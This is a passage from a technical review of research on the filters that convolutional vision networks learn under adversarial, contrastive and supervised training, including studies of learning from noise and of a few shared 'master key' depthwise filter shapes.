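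Kurtz, Bar and Giryes (2023), in *Group Orthogonalization Regularization For Vision Models Adaptation and Robustness*, combined a simpler penalty with adversarial training. They split each layer's output channels into groups and added to the objective

λ × Σᵢ ‖WᵢᵀWᵢ − I‖²

where Wᵢ has one column for each output channel in group i, the bars with the exponent mean the sum of squared entries, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They tested it on CIFAR-10 with two versions of adversarial training, TRADES and FAT, and two ways of keeping signals at a steady scale inside the network. Batch normalisation uses averages over many images, and group normalisation uses averages over groups of channels in one image. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks.

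| Training and normalisation | No penalty | λ = 0.00001 | λ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, batch | 52.45% | 53.14% | 52.33% |
| TRADES, group | 49.72% | 50.66% | 51.56% |
| FAT, batch | 43.62% | 43.71% | 43.39% |
| FAT, group | 34.19% | 45.04% | 44.52% |

With batch normalisation, the orthogonality penalty made almost no difference. The one large gain in accuracy under attack, nearly 11 points, came in a network without batch normalisation that had been performing badly. Its accuracy on unaltered images also rose, from 82.83% to 88.17%, and under attack it ended up only slightly more accurate than the batch-normalised version with no penalty. The penalty seems to have fixed a training problem in that network, so the gain is poor evidence that orthogonal filters make a network robust.

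*Improving Native CNN Robustness with Filter Frequency Regularization* (Lukasik, Gavrikov and colleagues, 2023) describes each 3×3 filter as a mixture of nine fixed patterns, from uniform (the lowest frequency) to finely alternating (the highest). In EfficientNet-B0, a fairly small modern network, adversarial training on CIFAR-10 shifted the first layers' filters towards low frequencies early in training. Deeper layers showed no clear difference, although Gavrikov and Keuper had found some of the largest shifts there. The two results may be compatible, because a layer's filters can become more varied while the average strength of each frequency stays the same.

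The thresholding filters fit this account less well. A filter whose only non-zero weight is in the centre contains more of the finest pattern than of the uniform one, and Lukasik and colleagues acknowledge that such filters are "hardly smooth". Adversarial training therefore doesn't seem to produce the same kind of first layer in every network.

They then penalised high frequencies in the first third or all of each network, without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, this raised the accuracy of a small ResNet-20 under AutoAttack from 10.78% to 29.14%, averaged over five runs, while accuracy on unaltered images fell from 91.29% to 90.54%. Rewriting the filters in terms of the nine patterns without the penalty gave only 11.97%, so nearly all the gain came from the penalty. Accuracy under attack also rose from 37.49% to 44.80% for ResNet-9 and from 45.51% to 53.50% for EfficientNet-B0.

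This is the best evidence that changing filters can by itself make a network more robust, because the networks never saw an attacked image during training. But the attacks were very weak, changing each pixel by at most 1/255, an eighth of the usual limit for CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, networks without adversarial training scored 0% under AutoAttack even at that limit. Adversarial training must therefore do much more than smooth the early filters.

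Adding the penalty to adversarial training helped a little. In a single run, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet improved from 22.33% to 24.32% accuracy under AutoAttack, a set of attacks. On CIFAR-10, ResNet-20 barely changed, from 36.09% to 36.47%. ResNet-9 rose from 0% to 40.14% under AutoAttack, but its accuracy under PGD, a single attack, was similar without the penalty (52.77%) and with it (51.80%).

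Favoring low frequencies may not be what makes networks more robust. Lukasik and colleagues cite another 2023 study in which amplifying high frequencies during adversarial training also improved robustness, with some loss of ordinary accuracy. If opposite changes can both help, the benefit may come partly from constraining the network, whichever frequencies are favored.

Swapping layers would test the thresholding filters more directly. One could copy the first layer of a robust network into a new network, freeze that layer and train the rest on ordinary images. If thresholding provides much of the protection, the new network should resist attacks far better than a normal one. One could also freeze an ordinary first layer and train the rest adversarially. If that network became as robust as one whose layers were all trained adversarially, robustness would not require the thresholding filters.

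## Do contrastive and other self-supervised objectives produce their own filters?

Contrastive learning can give a network distinctive filters, but the clearest evidence comes from very simple networks, which learn regular stripes. Nobody seems to have published a direct comparison of the 3×3 filters that full-sized networks learn from contrastive and supervised training.

### The missing comparison

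The eleven tasks in Gavrikov and Keuper's survey include autoencoding but not contrastive learning. One of the robust classifiers they surveyed apparently began with self-supervised training, but its developers then fine-tuned it to classify. ConvNeXt V2, which learns by masked autoencoding, came out after the survey, and its 7×7 filters would have been too large to include.

No published study appears to give D between a ResNet-50 trained with labels and one trained with SimCLR, MoCo or DINO, three popular self-supervised methods, so there is no counterpart to the D of 0.55 between robust and ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. The calculation would be easy, because developers have released the weights of several such networks. A ResNet-50 has so many 3×3 filters that sampling noise alone would produce a D of only about 0.0001. Explaining the result would be harder, because the released networks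 also differ in weight decay, training length and image alterations.

Ciga, Xu and Martel (2021), in *Resource and data efficient self supervised learning*, came closest. They compared the size of the weights in four ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one with labels and three with self-supervised methods. SimCLR is a standard contrastive method. SwAV sorts altered copies into clusters and rewards the network when two copies of an image land in the same one. BYOL trains a network to predict a second network's output for another copy of the image, and never pushes different images apart. The measure of size was the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It exceeded 1 for 0.5% of the filters in the supervised network, 68% in the BYOL network and 96% in the other two. (The researchers appear to count all the weights that feed one output channel as a single filter.)

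These differences are very large, but they are in the magnitude of the filters' weights, not the filters' shape, so D would not measure them. They may not affect what the networks compute. A ResNet-50 follows each convolution with batch normalisation, which divides every channel by its typical spread, so doubling all the weights that feed a channel leaves the result the same. Ciga and colleagues think the likely cause of the differences is weight decay, which contrastive methods usually set lower. If they are right, a supervised network with equally weak weight decay would have large weights too.

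A few studies have looked at first-layer filters directly. *Improving Medical Image Classification in Noisy Labels Using Only Self-supervised Pretraining* (2023) shows 16 randomly chosen filters from a ResNet-18 after several kinds of training on medical images. The filters learned with SimCLR, or by predicting how an image is rotated, looked more like the supervised ones than the filters learned by solving jigsaw puzzles did. The paper attributes this to the puzzles breaking up the image, while the other two tasks keep it whole. *On the Robustness of Pretraining and Self-Supervision* (2021) compares four networks for retinal photographs and reports that the eigenvalues of the first layer had slightly lower peaks and heavier tails after self-supervised training. With so few networks, either result could be due to chance.

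Preprocessing can affect the learned filters as much as the objective does. *Deep Clustering for Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features* (2018) introduced DeepCluster, which alternates between grouping images by the network's outputs and training the network to predict the groups. After training on ordinary colour images, most of the network's first-layer filters captured only colour. Training on images passed through a Sobel filter, which highlights edges, produced edge detectors instead.

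### Two parts of a contrastive loss

Torralba and Weiss explain mathematically why a contrastive objective should favour particular filters. They start from a standard objective, or loss. For an image x, an altered copy Tx and other images x′, it is

loss = −log [ e^(−t·d(x, Tx)) / ( e^(−t·d(x, Tx)) + Σ e^(−t·d(x, x′)) ) ]

Here d is the squared distance between the network's outputs for two images, and t controls how sharply the loss depends on distance. Suppose t is 1, the copy is at a squared distance of 0.1, and two other images are at 1 and 2. The loss is 0.44. It rises to 0.86 if the copy moves to 1, and falls to 0.19 if the copy stays at 0.1 and the other two images move to 2 and 3.

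The logarithm of the fraction splits into two parts. The alignment loss, t·d(x, Tx), is small when an image and its copy have similar outputs. The uniformity loss is the logarithm of the denominator. With many other images, the copy contributes almost nothing to the sum in the denominator, so this loss depends on how widely the outputs for different images spread out. The network could also reduce it by multiplying all its outputs by a large number, so the theory fixes their total variance at 1.

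If the outputs follow a bell curve, the uniformity loss depends only on their variance σᵢ² in each principal direction:

−½ Σ log(σᵢ² + ε) − ½ Σ σᵢ² / (σᵢ² + ε), where ε = 1/(2t)

With two directions and an ε of 0.5, variances of 0.5 and 0.5 give −0.50, while 0.9 and 0.1 give −0.32. Lower is better, so the network does best by spreading its variance evenly, which is called whitening. The bell-curve assumption seems harmless in practice, since a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 had nearly the same accuracy with the original loss as with the simplified one.

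### Why stripes are the best filters

The next step depends on stationarity, a property of large photo collections. Neighbouring pixels are related in much the same way on the left of a picture as on the right, so moving every picture a few pixels sideways would not change the collection's statistics.

A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of striped patterns, or sinusoids. Each pattern has a coefficient that records how strong the stripes are and where the bright bands fall. Shifting an image keeps the strengths the same but moves each pattern through part of its cycle, and narrow stripes move through more of their cycle than wide ones. If the coefficients of two patterns were correlated, a shift would therefore change the correlation. But in a stationary collection a shift can't change any statistic, so the correlation must be zero. (This is exact if pixels that leave one side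 of the image reappear on the other, and approximately true of large images without that assumption.)

Each coefficient is also a weighted sum of many pixels, so it roughly follows a bell curve. Uncorrelated quantities that jointly follow bell curves are independent. Across the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the squared strengths of 32 randomly chosen coefficients were almost uncorrelated. The same was true of fractal noise, which looks nothing like a photograph.

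The network in the theory has one convolutional layer. It squares each filter's outputs, averages them over the whole image, and takes weighted sums of the averages. Position is lost in the averaging, so a filter h measures only a mixture of stripe strengths, up to a constant:

average squared output = Σₖ |h(k)|² × |x(k)|²

where x(k) and h(k) are the Fourier coefficients of the image and the filter at frequency k. The uniformity loss favours outputs that are uncorrelated and equally variable. The squared strengths are already independent, so the network can meet this goal by measuring frequencies one at a time and dividing each by its average power in the dataset, g(k). A filter that responds to only one frequency is a sinusoid.

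Stripe filters are optimal, but other filters can be too, because a later layer can sometimes unmix the outputs of filters that each respond to several frequencies. Torralba and Weiss prove that stripes are the only solution when the final weights are fixed at a random rotation and there are as many filters as outputs.

The theory gives no reason to expect the training images to affect the filters for the easiest alterations. If the copies differ only by a wrap-around shift, a change of brightness or contrast, or a blur that removes the finest detail, the network can ignore the change completely, and any set of frequencies coarse enough to survive the blur is equally good. The division by g(k) makes the final weights depend on the dataset, but the same filters would be optimal for photographs and fractals.

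### How the data select the frequencies

Adding random noise to the copies changes this, because a network with one layer can't remove noise completely. Some frequencies now suffer more than others. With noise of variance σ², each frequency has an eigenvalue

λₖ = (16σ²g(k) + 8σ⁴) / g(k)²

which compares how much the noise changes the measured power with how much that power varies between images. For a σ² of 0.01, a frequency with an average power of 1 has an eigenvalue of 0.16. At a power of 0.1 the eigenvalue is 1.68, and at 0.01 it is 24. In photographs, power falls as the stripes get narrower, so the finest stripes are the least reliable.

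The network must divide its fixed variance between the frequencies. The best division comes from a waterfilling algorithm, a type of method that communications engineers use to share power between noisy channels. Every frequency starts with a share Pₖ of zero. At each step, the algorithm gives a small amount of variance to the frequency with the lowest score, where

score = λₖ − ε/(Pₖ + ε) − (ε/(Pₖ + ε))²

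The score is proportional to the change in the loss when that frequency gets a little more variance. It rises as the share grows, like the water level in a vessel with an uneven floor, where the deepest part fills first and any part above the final level stays dry.

Suppose three frequencies have eigenvalues of 0, 0.5 and 3, and ε is 0.5. At the start, ε/(Pₖ + ε) is 1 for all three, so each score is the eigenvalue minus 2.

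| Eigenvalue | Starting score | Final share of variance | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 0.73 | −0.57 |
| 0.5 | −1.5 | 0.27 | −0.57 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The algorithm first gives variance only to the frequency with an eigenvalue of 0, until that frequency's share reaches about 0.11 and its score rises to −1.5. It then divides the variance between the two lowest frequencies in the table so that their scores stay equal, and it stops when the shares add up to 1. The last frequency gets no variance because its eigenvalue would have to be below about 1.43.

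The network turns a share into a weight by multiplying the measured power at each frequency by √Pₖ/g(k). When shares are equal, a frequency with a tenth of the power gets a multiplier ten times as large, which favours fine stripes. Very fine stripes get no share because of the noise. Together these effects produce the preference for mid-range stripe widths.

Training settings affect the division too. With the same three eigenvalues but an ε of 0.05 (a t of 10 instead of 1), the shares become 0.92, 0.08 and 0. More noise also changes every eigenvalue. Two networks trained on the same images could therefore favour different stripe widths, and a researcher who compared only their filters might wrongly attribute the difference to the data.

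### What happened in the experiments

To test the theory, Torralba and Weiss trained networks with 256 filters of size 11×11 and 32 outputs on nine datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet, and six synthetic sets made of either fractal noise with different spectra or "dead leaves" (simple shapes scattered on top of each other). Most images were greyscale, and the two copies of each image were equal-sized crops from different positions.

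The stripes appeared on all nine datasets, even when the researchers replaced squaring with the more common step of setting negative values to zero. The data determined which frequencies the network was most sensitive to. For fractal noise, these frequencies formed a ring, meaning stripes of about the same width in every direction. The stripes were wider when the noise's power fell more steeply with frequency. For CIFAR-10, the frequencies formed a diamond. In colour images, each sinusoid varied along only one of three colour axes, roughly light–dark, red–green and blue–yellow.

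Stripes appeared even when the two "copies" were identical. The alignment loss is then always zero, so the uniformity loss alone must be enough to produce them. Making the copies mirror images of each other produced filters with left–right symmetry, some of them sums of two sinusoids.

The stripes changed to local patches when the alterations combined left–right flips, crops of varying size and shape, and stronger colour changes, presumably because localised filters then give more similar outputs for an image and its altered copy. Supervised networks also usually learn localised edge detectors in their first layer, so a distinctive contrastive filter may largely disappear under realistic training.

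On CIFAR-10 with shifted crops, the stripes grew narrower as training went on. Recognition accuracy peaked after about 100 passes through the data and then declined, although the loss kept falling. Comparing datasets fairly would require stopping training at the same point.

The experiments also lack a control trained with labels. Averaging over the whole image limits this network to measuring stripe strengths, whatever its objective, so part of the regularity may come from the architecture. Training with labels wouldn't particularly favour separating frequencies, because any mixture that distinguishes cats from lorries would be enough. A supervised version would therefore probably learn less regular filters, which would be easy to check. The theory doesn't cover deeper networks, whose later filters receive the outputs of earlier ones instead of images.

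### Learning from noise

If early filters depend only on broad statistics such as the power spectrum, a network might learn useful filters without photographs. Baradad, Wulff and colleagues tested this idea in *Learning to See by Looking at Noise* (2021), and the theory grew partly out of their experiment. They trained ResNet-50s contrastively on synthetic images, froze them, and trained a linear classifier on top to recognise ImageNet photographs.

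| Images for contrastive training | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet photographs | 67.50% |
| Places photographs | 55.59% |
| Four kinds of synthetic image together | 40.06% |
| Images from an untrained generator with edge-like filters | 38.12% |
| Noise with photograph-like spectrum, colours and textures | 35.28% |
| FractalDB fractals | 23.86% |
| Dead leaves | 20.00% |
| None (random weights) | 4.36% |

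Synthetic images thus provided a good part of what was needed to train the network, but real ones were far better. Because the classifier used the output of the whole network, the results don't show how much of the gap came from early layers. They also measure usefulness, and two sets of filters can be equally useful without being alike.

Baradad and colleagues generated pictures that strongly activated particular channels in smaller, AlexNet-based networks trained on synthetic images. The features didn't look like noise, but a network trained on upright squares responded only to horizontal and vertical structure, the only kind in its training data. The training images clearly shaped what this network detected, though the researchers judged this by eye and did not compare the filters themselves.

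Accuracy was only weakly related to how steeply the synthetic images' power spectrum fell, as long as the slope stayed within the normal range for photographs. Similarity in colour mattered more, with a correlation of −0.57 between colour distance and accuracy. The best predictor was the overall distance from the test images, measured using an existing network's features (−0.85). In the one-layer networks of Torralba and Weiss, however, synthetic images were more useful for recognising CIFAR-10 when their spectrum was closer to that of CIFAR-10. The results probably differ because a one-layer network with averaging can use little besides the spectrum, while a deep network can also use shapes and their arrangement.

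In *Shaping Useful Noise*, Choi, Torralba and colleagues (2026) propose another criterion for choosing synthetic training images. They use a model of ImageNet photographs to calculate how probable each synthetic image is, then compare the spread of these values with the spread for real photographs. Plain scenes tend to be probable and dense textures improbable, so a good synthetic set needs some of both. Across nine synthetic datasets, transformers trained with DINO tended to be less accurate when the mismatch between the two spreads was larger (rank correlation −0.87). The researchers also found the measure useful in Baradad and colleagues' convolutional set-up, but nobody has yet tested whether it predicts how the filters will look.

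### Learning from a single photograph

Asano, Rupprecht and Vedaldi (2019), in *A critical analysis of self-supervision*, trained networks on a single image. They cropped, rescaled, rotated and recoloured it to make about 1.28 million versions, as many images as in ImageNet's training set. They then trained an AlexNet with each of three methods: DeepCluster, RotNet (which predicts rotation) and BiGAN (a generative adversarial network). To test each layer, they froze the network and trained a linear classifier on that layer's output. The table gives the classifiers' accuracy on ImageNet in percent.

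| Training | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels, all of ImageNet | 19.3 | 36.3 | 44.2 | 48.3 | 50.5 |
| DeepCluster, all of ImageNet | 18.0 | 32.5 | 39.2 | 37.2 | 30.6 |
| DeepCluster, one photograph | 20.7 | 31.5 | 32.5 | 28.5 | 21.0 |
| RotNet, all of ImageNet | 18.8 | 31.7 | 38.7 | 38.2 | 36.5 |
| RotNet, one photograph | 19.9 | 30.2 | 30.6 | 27.6 | 21.9 |
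| BiGAN, all of ImageNet | 17.7 | 24.5 | 31.0 | 29.9 | 28.0 |
| BiGAN, one photograph | 20.4 | 30.9 | 33.4 | 28.4 | 16.0 |
| None (random weights) | 11.6 | 17.1 | 16.9 | 16.3 | 14.1 |

In the first layer, training on one photograph worked slightly better than training on a million, with or without labels. By the fifth layer, it worked far worse. The objective also mattered in the deeper layers, where the self-supervised networks did much worse than the supervised one even when trained on all of ImageNet.

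The photograph was 2,560 pixels wide and 1,920 high, and a first-layer filter in AlexNet covers only 11×11 pixels, so even one photograph contains nearly five million overlapping patches of that size, including edges in many directions. A separate test on CIFAR-10 measured the effect of the alterations. A small network trained on identical copies of one image scored 57.9% at the first layer, about the same as random weights (57.8%). Rescaling alone raised this to 67.9%, compared with 66.5% for supervised training.

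Asano and colleagues also froze the first two layers and trained the rest of the network on ImageNet with labels. Accuracy was 52.5% with layers from DeepCluster, 51.4% with BiGAN and 49.5% with RotNet, compared with 59.4% for an ordinary supervised network and 42.6% for one with two random frozen layers. DeepCluster's layers closed only about three-fifths of the gap between random and supervised layers, though the researchers describe the DeepCluster and BiGAN results as close to the supervised one. Freezing may explain some of the remaining gap, because the supervised network could adjust all its layers to each other. When the researchers let the copied layers keep learning, the network reached full supervised performance.

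This study is unusual in applying several objectives to the same image in the same architecture. The first-layer filters broadly resembled supervised ones, with edge detectors and blobs of colour, but they varied with the objective. BiGAN learned many edge detectors, while DeepCluster learned many similar, point-like filters. Both sets worked about equally well, which suggests that the objective can change first-layer filters without making them much more or less useful. However, the methods also differed in how they cropped and flipped the image, and the researchers compared the filters only by eye.

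### Similar activations, different filters

Much of the research on whether supervised and self-supervised networks are alike compares their activations, the outputs of each layer, rather than their filters. For *Do Self-Supervised and Supervised Methods Learn Similar Visual Representations?*, Grigg, Busbridge and colleagues (2021) trained six ResNet-50s on CIFAR-10, three with labels and three with SimCLR. They compared the networks using centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how closely two layers match in which images they represent as similar.

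To compute it, one lists the similarity of every pair of images according to one layer in a table K, and does the same for the other layer in a table L. After centring both tables, one multiplies matching entries and adds up the products, written HSIC(K, L). Then

CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The result is 1 if the two tables have the same pattern and 0 if they are unrelated.

Two layers can have a CKA of 1 without sharing any filters. Suppose one network has the vertical-edge filter from the first example and the same filter rotated by 90 degrees. Another network has their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, which are two diagonal-edge filters. The second network's outputs are a rotation of the first network's, so the similarities between images stay the same and CKA, measured before any nonlinear step, is 1. D would still be large because it compares the filters'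 patterns.

Grigg and colleagues found similar activations in the earliest layers, which they think may reflect shared building blocks such as Gabor filters. In a ResNet, each block adds a correction to the signal that passes through it. These corrections differed considerably between SimCLR and supervised training, but the accumulated signal remained similar until the last few layers. There, the supervised networks' activations rapidly came to reflect the labelled classes, while the SimCLR networks became less sensitive to alterations to the images. Since filters produce the corrections, the filters in the middle layers could well differ more than the similar signals suggest. Or the filters could have similar shapes but connect the channels differently. CKA can't distinguish between these possibilities because it compares activations, not filters.

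The training recipes also differed. SimCLR ran for 1,300 passes through the data with strong alterations, while supervised training ran for 300 with milder ones. *A Spectral Theory of Neural Prediction and Alignment* (2023), which studies how well networks' activations predict the responses of brain cells, likewise reports no clear difference in prediction error between supervised ResNet-50s and those trained with SimCLR, MoCo or Barlow Twins, another self-supervised method. Testing whether the objective changes the filters would require training the same ResNet-50 with labels and with SimCLR, using the same alterations, weight decay and number of passes, and checking whether D between the two objectives exceeds D between seeds.

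## Do networks settle on the same few filters?

Networks with depthwise layers tend to learn the same few filter shapes, at least when they train on ImageNet. In one such network, eight shapes can replace thousands of filters with a modest loss of accuracy. But two networks can share all their shapes yet use them in different proportions, and those proportions could depend partly on the training data.

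### Clusters of depthwise filters

Recurring shapes are easier to spot in depthwise layers than in ordinary ones, whose weights also mix channels. In *Unveiling the Unseen*, Babaiee, Kiasari and colleagues (2024) gathered more than a million 7×7 filters, and as many 5×5 ones, from networks trained on ImageNet. They subtracted each filter's average and scaled the result to length 1. Then they trained an autoencoder to compress each filter into a single number between 0 and 1 and rebuild the filter from that number. Similar filters tend to get similar numbers. The researchers looked at the filters rebuilt from 500 evenly spaced numbers and identified ten recurring shapes by hand.

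The most common shapes are a bright spot with a darker surround and the reverse. Both are differences of Gaussians, meaning one bell curve minus another of a different width. Crosses and edge detectors are also common, and a few filters respond to thin lines.

A 7×7 filter counted as classified if its cosine similarity with at least one of 10,000 rebuilt filters was about 0.7 or more. The reported share of classified filters was over 95% in ConvNeXt V2 and over 90% in ConvNeXt. A similarity of 0.7 is very unlikely to arise by chance, since two random 7×7 filters typically have a similarity of about 0.14. But matched filters can still differ a lot, because at that threshold the rebuilt filter accounts for only 49% (0.7²) of the variation in the original.

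The shares are also much lower in other designs, and they fall as networks grow. These are the figures for networks trained on the thousand-class ImageNet:

| Design | Smaller version | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 | 97.3% (Tiny) | 82.1% (Huge) |
| ConvNeXt | 95.2% (Tiny) | 91.3% (Large) |
| HorNet | 80.7% (Tiny) | 68.6% (Large) |
| MogaNet | 80.8% (Tiny) | 55.3% (Extra large) |
| ConvMixer | 58.0% (20 layers) | 56.7% (32 layers) |

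Babaiee and colleagues suggest that the shapes become clearer as models improve. Some comparisons between designs fit this, but ConvNeXt V2 Huge has far more unclassified filters than Tiny, even though it is more accurate. More training data doesn't reliably make the shapes clearer either. With a larger version of ImageNet, the share of classified filters rose from 90.8% to 96.6% in ConvNeXt V2 Large but fell from 95.2% to 88.1% in ConvNeXt Tiny.

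The method also worked poorly on 3×3 filters, the size Gavrikov and Keuper surveyed. A simpler clustering method, used for these filters instead, revealed similar spots and edges in MobileNetV3.

### From thousands of filters to eight

In their 2025 search for "master key filters", Babaiee and colleagues asked how few shapes a trained network could manage with. They again trained an autoencoder with a one-number code on 7×7 filters, and took 50 evenly spaced samples from it as candidates. They then replaced every depthwise filter y in a trained network with the nearest copy of a candidate x, where a copy has the form ax + b. If x has an average of zero and a length of 1, the best values are

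a = x₁y₁ + x₂y₂ + … and b = the average of y

Here is how this works for a 3×3 filter, with the vertical-edge filter from the first example as the candidate:

```
 learned filter        nearest copy
  0   1   2           -0.33   1   2.33
 -2   1   4           -1.67   1   3.67
  0   1   2           -0.33   1   2.33
```

Scaling the candidate to length 1 gives a = 4.62 and b = 1. The copy captures 97% of the variation in the learned filter. Since a can be negative, a bright spot and a dark spot count as the same shape.

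To shorten the list of candidates, the researchers ran a greedy search on ConvNeXt V2 Tiny. At each step, they tested removing each remaining candidate and discarded the one whose removal reduced accuracy least. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until about ten were left and fell steeply below eight. They then took the best ten, added four close variants of each, and ran the search again, ending with eight filters.

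The table gives accuracy on ImageNet after replacing the filters, with no retraining.

| Filters used | ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | ConvNeXt V2 Huge | HorNet Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original filters | 83.0% | 86.3% | 82.3% |
| 50 evenly spaced candidates | 75.4% | 84.0% | 79.4% |
| 25 evenly spaced candidates | 66.9% | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| 10 evenly spaced candidates | 1.0% | 2.0% | 66.3% |
| Eight from the search | 76.7% | 82.8% | 76.0% |
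| Eight random filters | 0.10% | 0.09% | 0.96% |

ConvNeXt V2 Huge has 49,632 depthwise filters, so a loss of 3.5 percentage points is small. The HorNet result is also notable, because HorNet has a different design and was not used in the greedy search. Repeating the search on ConvNeXt V2 Pico, a smaller network, produced a similar set of eight filters.

The comparison with random filters is less informative than it looks. Eight random filters reduce the ConvNeXt networks to chance accuracy, which is 0.1% with a thousand classes. But ten evenly spaced candidates reduce them nearly to chance too, even though these come from an autoencoder trained on real filters. Failing this test therefore doesn't show that a set of filters is unlike what networks learn. A harder test would compare the eight chosen filters with other carefully chosen sets of the same size.

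"Eight filters" also understates how much of the original network remains. Every filter keeps its own a and b, a total of 13,248 numbers in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, and is matched to one of the eight shapes individually. Tiny still loses 6.3 points, so the details that the copies leave out matter to that network.

### What the eight filters look like

Babaiee and colleagues published all the weights. Four of the filters have a large weight directly below, to the right of, above or to the left of the centre and a weaker weight of the opposite sign at the centre, so they roughly compare a pixel with its neighbour. Two more compare the pixels on either side of the centre, one horizontally and the other vertically.

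The remaining two filters are almost single pixels. One has a central weight of 0.98 and slightly negative weights around it, so it sharpens the image a little. The other has a central weight of 0.92 and about 0.15 on each of the four adjacent pixels, so it blurs the image a little. Their cosine similarity is about 0.91, well above the 0.7 that counted as a match in the clustering study. Yet the greedy search kept both, which suggests that networks depend on differences too small for the clustering to separate.

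The 2025 model by Lindeberg and colleagues describes these shapes with scale-space theory, a mathematical account of how to analyse images at different levels of detail. The theory starts from requirements such as treating all directions alike and never creating new structure by smoothing, and it arrives at bell curves and their derivatives. On a pixel grid, the smoothing weight at n pixels from the centre is

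T(n) = e^(−s) I_n(s)

where s is the amount of smoothing and I_n is a modified Bessel function, a standard function in physics. Each idealised filter smooths the image in this way and, except for the blur, then takes differences between pixels.

The theory predicts that if a filter is the derivative of a bell curve, its absolute weights will have twice as much variance along the direction of the derivative as across it. For the two filters that compare opposite sides of the centre, the ratios are 2.08 and 2.05. The theory also predicts that a filter that subtracts one pixel from the next will have its absolute weights centred half a pixel from the middle. The four filters of this kind fit less closely, with distances between 0.56 and 0.69 pixels.

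Lindeberg and colleagues then replaced the learned filters in ConvNeXt V2 Tiny with the idealised ones and found that the network was almost as accurate. The idealised filters worked best when they matched the spread of each learned filter, and less well when they matched its individual weights as closely as possible. Letting the network learn the amount of smoothing improved accuracy only slightly.

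Simple mathematics can evidently describe the eight filters. But the researchers tested the idealised filters in the same network that had supplied the originals, so the result is not independent evidence that other networks converge on them.

### Other frozen filters work too

Babaiee and colleagues also trained networks from scratch with the eight shapes frozen. They trained only b in each depthwise filter, because the pointwise layers can supply the strength a. Some published ConvNeXt V2 networks were first trained with masked autoencoding and others were not, so the frozen-shape networks can be compared with both versions.

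| Network | Eight frozen shapes | Trained filters, no pretraining | Trained filters, with masked autoencoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt V2 Pico | 80.2% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Tiny | 82.7% | 82.5% | 82.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Base | 84.6% | 84.3% | 84.9% |
| ConvNeXt V2 Large | 85.4% | 84.5% | 85.8% |
| HorNet Tiny | 81.8% | 82.3% | – |

The frozen ConvNeXt V2 networks did slightly better than the ones that learned their own filters without pretraining. The paper reports no error bars, so the smaller gaps could be due to chance, but these networks clearly don't need thousands of individually trained filters.

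Many other frozen filters also work well, so this doesn't show that networks converge on these eight shapes. In *Understanding the Covariance Structure of Convolutional Filters*, Trockman, Willmott and Kolter (2022) studied how the weights of depthwise filters vary together. For 7×7 filters, this gives a 49 × 49 table of covariances for each layer. They drew new random filters from a Gaussian distribution with the same covariances and used them as another network's initial filters.

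Covariances from one network were useful in others with different widths, depths and filter sizes. On CIFAR-10, covariances from a ConvMixer with 32 filters per layer even produced better starting filters for a 256-filter ConvMixer than those from a trained 256-filter network. The covariances therefore seem to depend little on the exact network.

Trockman and colleagues then wrote down a formula for the covariances, so that no trained network was needed. For two weights at positions p and q, measured from the centre of the filter, it amounts to

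covariance = ½ [(g(p) + g(q)) × g(p − q) − g(p) × g(q)]

where g is a bell curve that equals 1 at zero and falls with distance. (The full version also wraps around at the edges and widens g in deeper layers.) The first part makes neighbouring weights vary together and concentrates the variation near the centre. For example, if g falls to 0.61 at one pixel and 0.01 at three, the central weight has a variance of 0.5 and a weight three pixels away has a variance of only 0.01.

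After 50 passes through ImageNet, ConvNeXt-Tiny reached 76.0% accuracy with ordinary training and 64.2% with ordinary random filters that stayed frozen. With frozen random filters from the formula, it reached 75.2%, closing more than nine-tenths of the gap. These filters vary continuously and don't fall into eight shapes, so a network may need only smooth patterns of suitable sizes, of which the eight are a convenient selection.

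The formula worked poorly for 3×3 filters, which Trockman and colleagues think have a fundamentally different structure. They also noticed finer detail in the filter covariances of networks trained on ImageNet than in those of networks trained on CIFAR-10. The data could explain this difference, but the researchers suggest it may arise because the ImageNet networks divided their images into larger patches.

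### Ordinary convolutions

Babaiee and colleagues saw no recognisable shapes in randomly chosen filters from VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which use ordinary convolutions. Guth and Ménard used principal component analysis and did find a common structure in such filters. In VGG-11, the main patterns of variation were much the same in every layer after the first, and filters of size 3×3, 5×5 and 7×7 had visibly corresponding patterns. The layers differed mainly in how much their filters varied along each pattern.

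These findings are compatible because each filter in an ordinary layer can be a blend of several shapes, and blends look irregular even when they share the same small set of shapes. Guth and Ménard tested this by freezing five of the patterns, along with their negatives, and training only the channel mixing. The network kept most of its accuracy.

However, shared principal components are weaker evidence of convergence than shared filters. For almost any collection of smooth patches, the components tend to be a blur, then a gradient in each direction, then finer alternations. Two networks could therefore have the same components simply because both learned smooth filters, and the filter shift D between them could still be large.

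Guth and Ménard also compared the mixing weights, which is harder because the numbering of channels is arbitrary. One network's fifth channel may correspond to a blend of several channels in another. To line them up, the researchers showed both networks the same images and found the rotation A that minimises the average of

‖Aφ(x) − φ′(x)‖²

where φ(x) and φ′(x) are the two networks' outputs for image x at a given layer. They then applied the rotation to the next layer's weights and compared the main directions in which those weights vary.

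These directions agreed well in the early and middle layers, even for networks trained on two sets of ImageNet photographs with no classes in common, but the agreement weakened towards the last layers. Networks also used more directions when trained on datasets with more classes or more variety, so it could be possible to infer something about the training data from the number of directions. But all the images were again small photographs, so the mixing weights of networks trained on X-rays might agree less well.

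### Shared weight subspaces

Kaushik and colleagues claim more broadly that networks with the same architecture end up in a common "universal subspace" whatever they train on. Their largest test on images used about 500 vision transformers from Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. These networks have no convolutional filters beyond the first layer, so the test is only indirect evidence about filters. The researchers found 16 main directions and used them to rebuild five other transformers, whose average accuracy fell from 91.3% to 87.8%.

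The most likely weakness in this evidence is that many of the 500 models probably began with the same weights, since developers usually fine-tune a published transformer instead of training one from scratch. Models fine-tuned from the same network would share directions even if training on different images did not tend to make networks alike.

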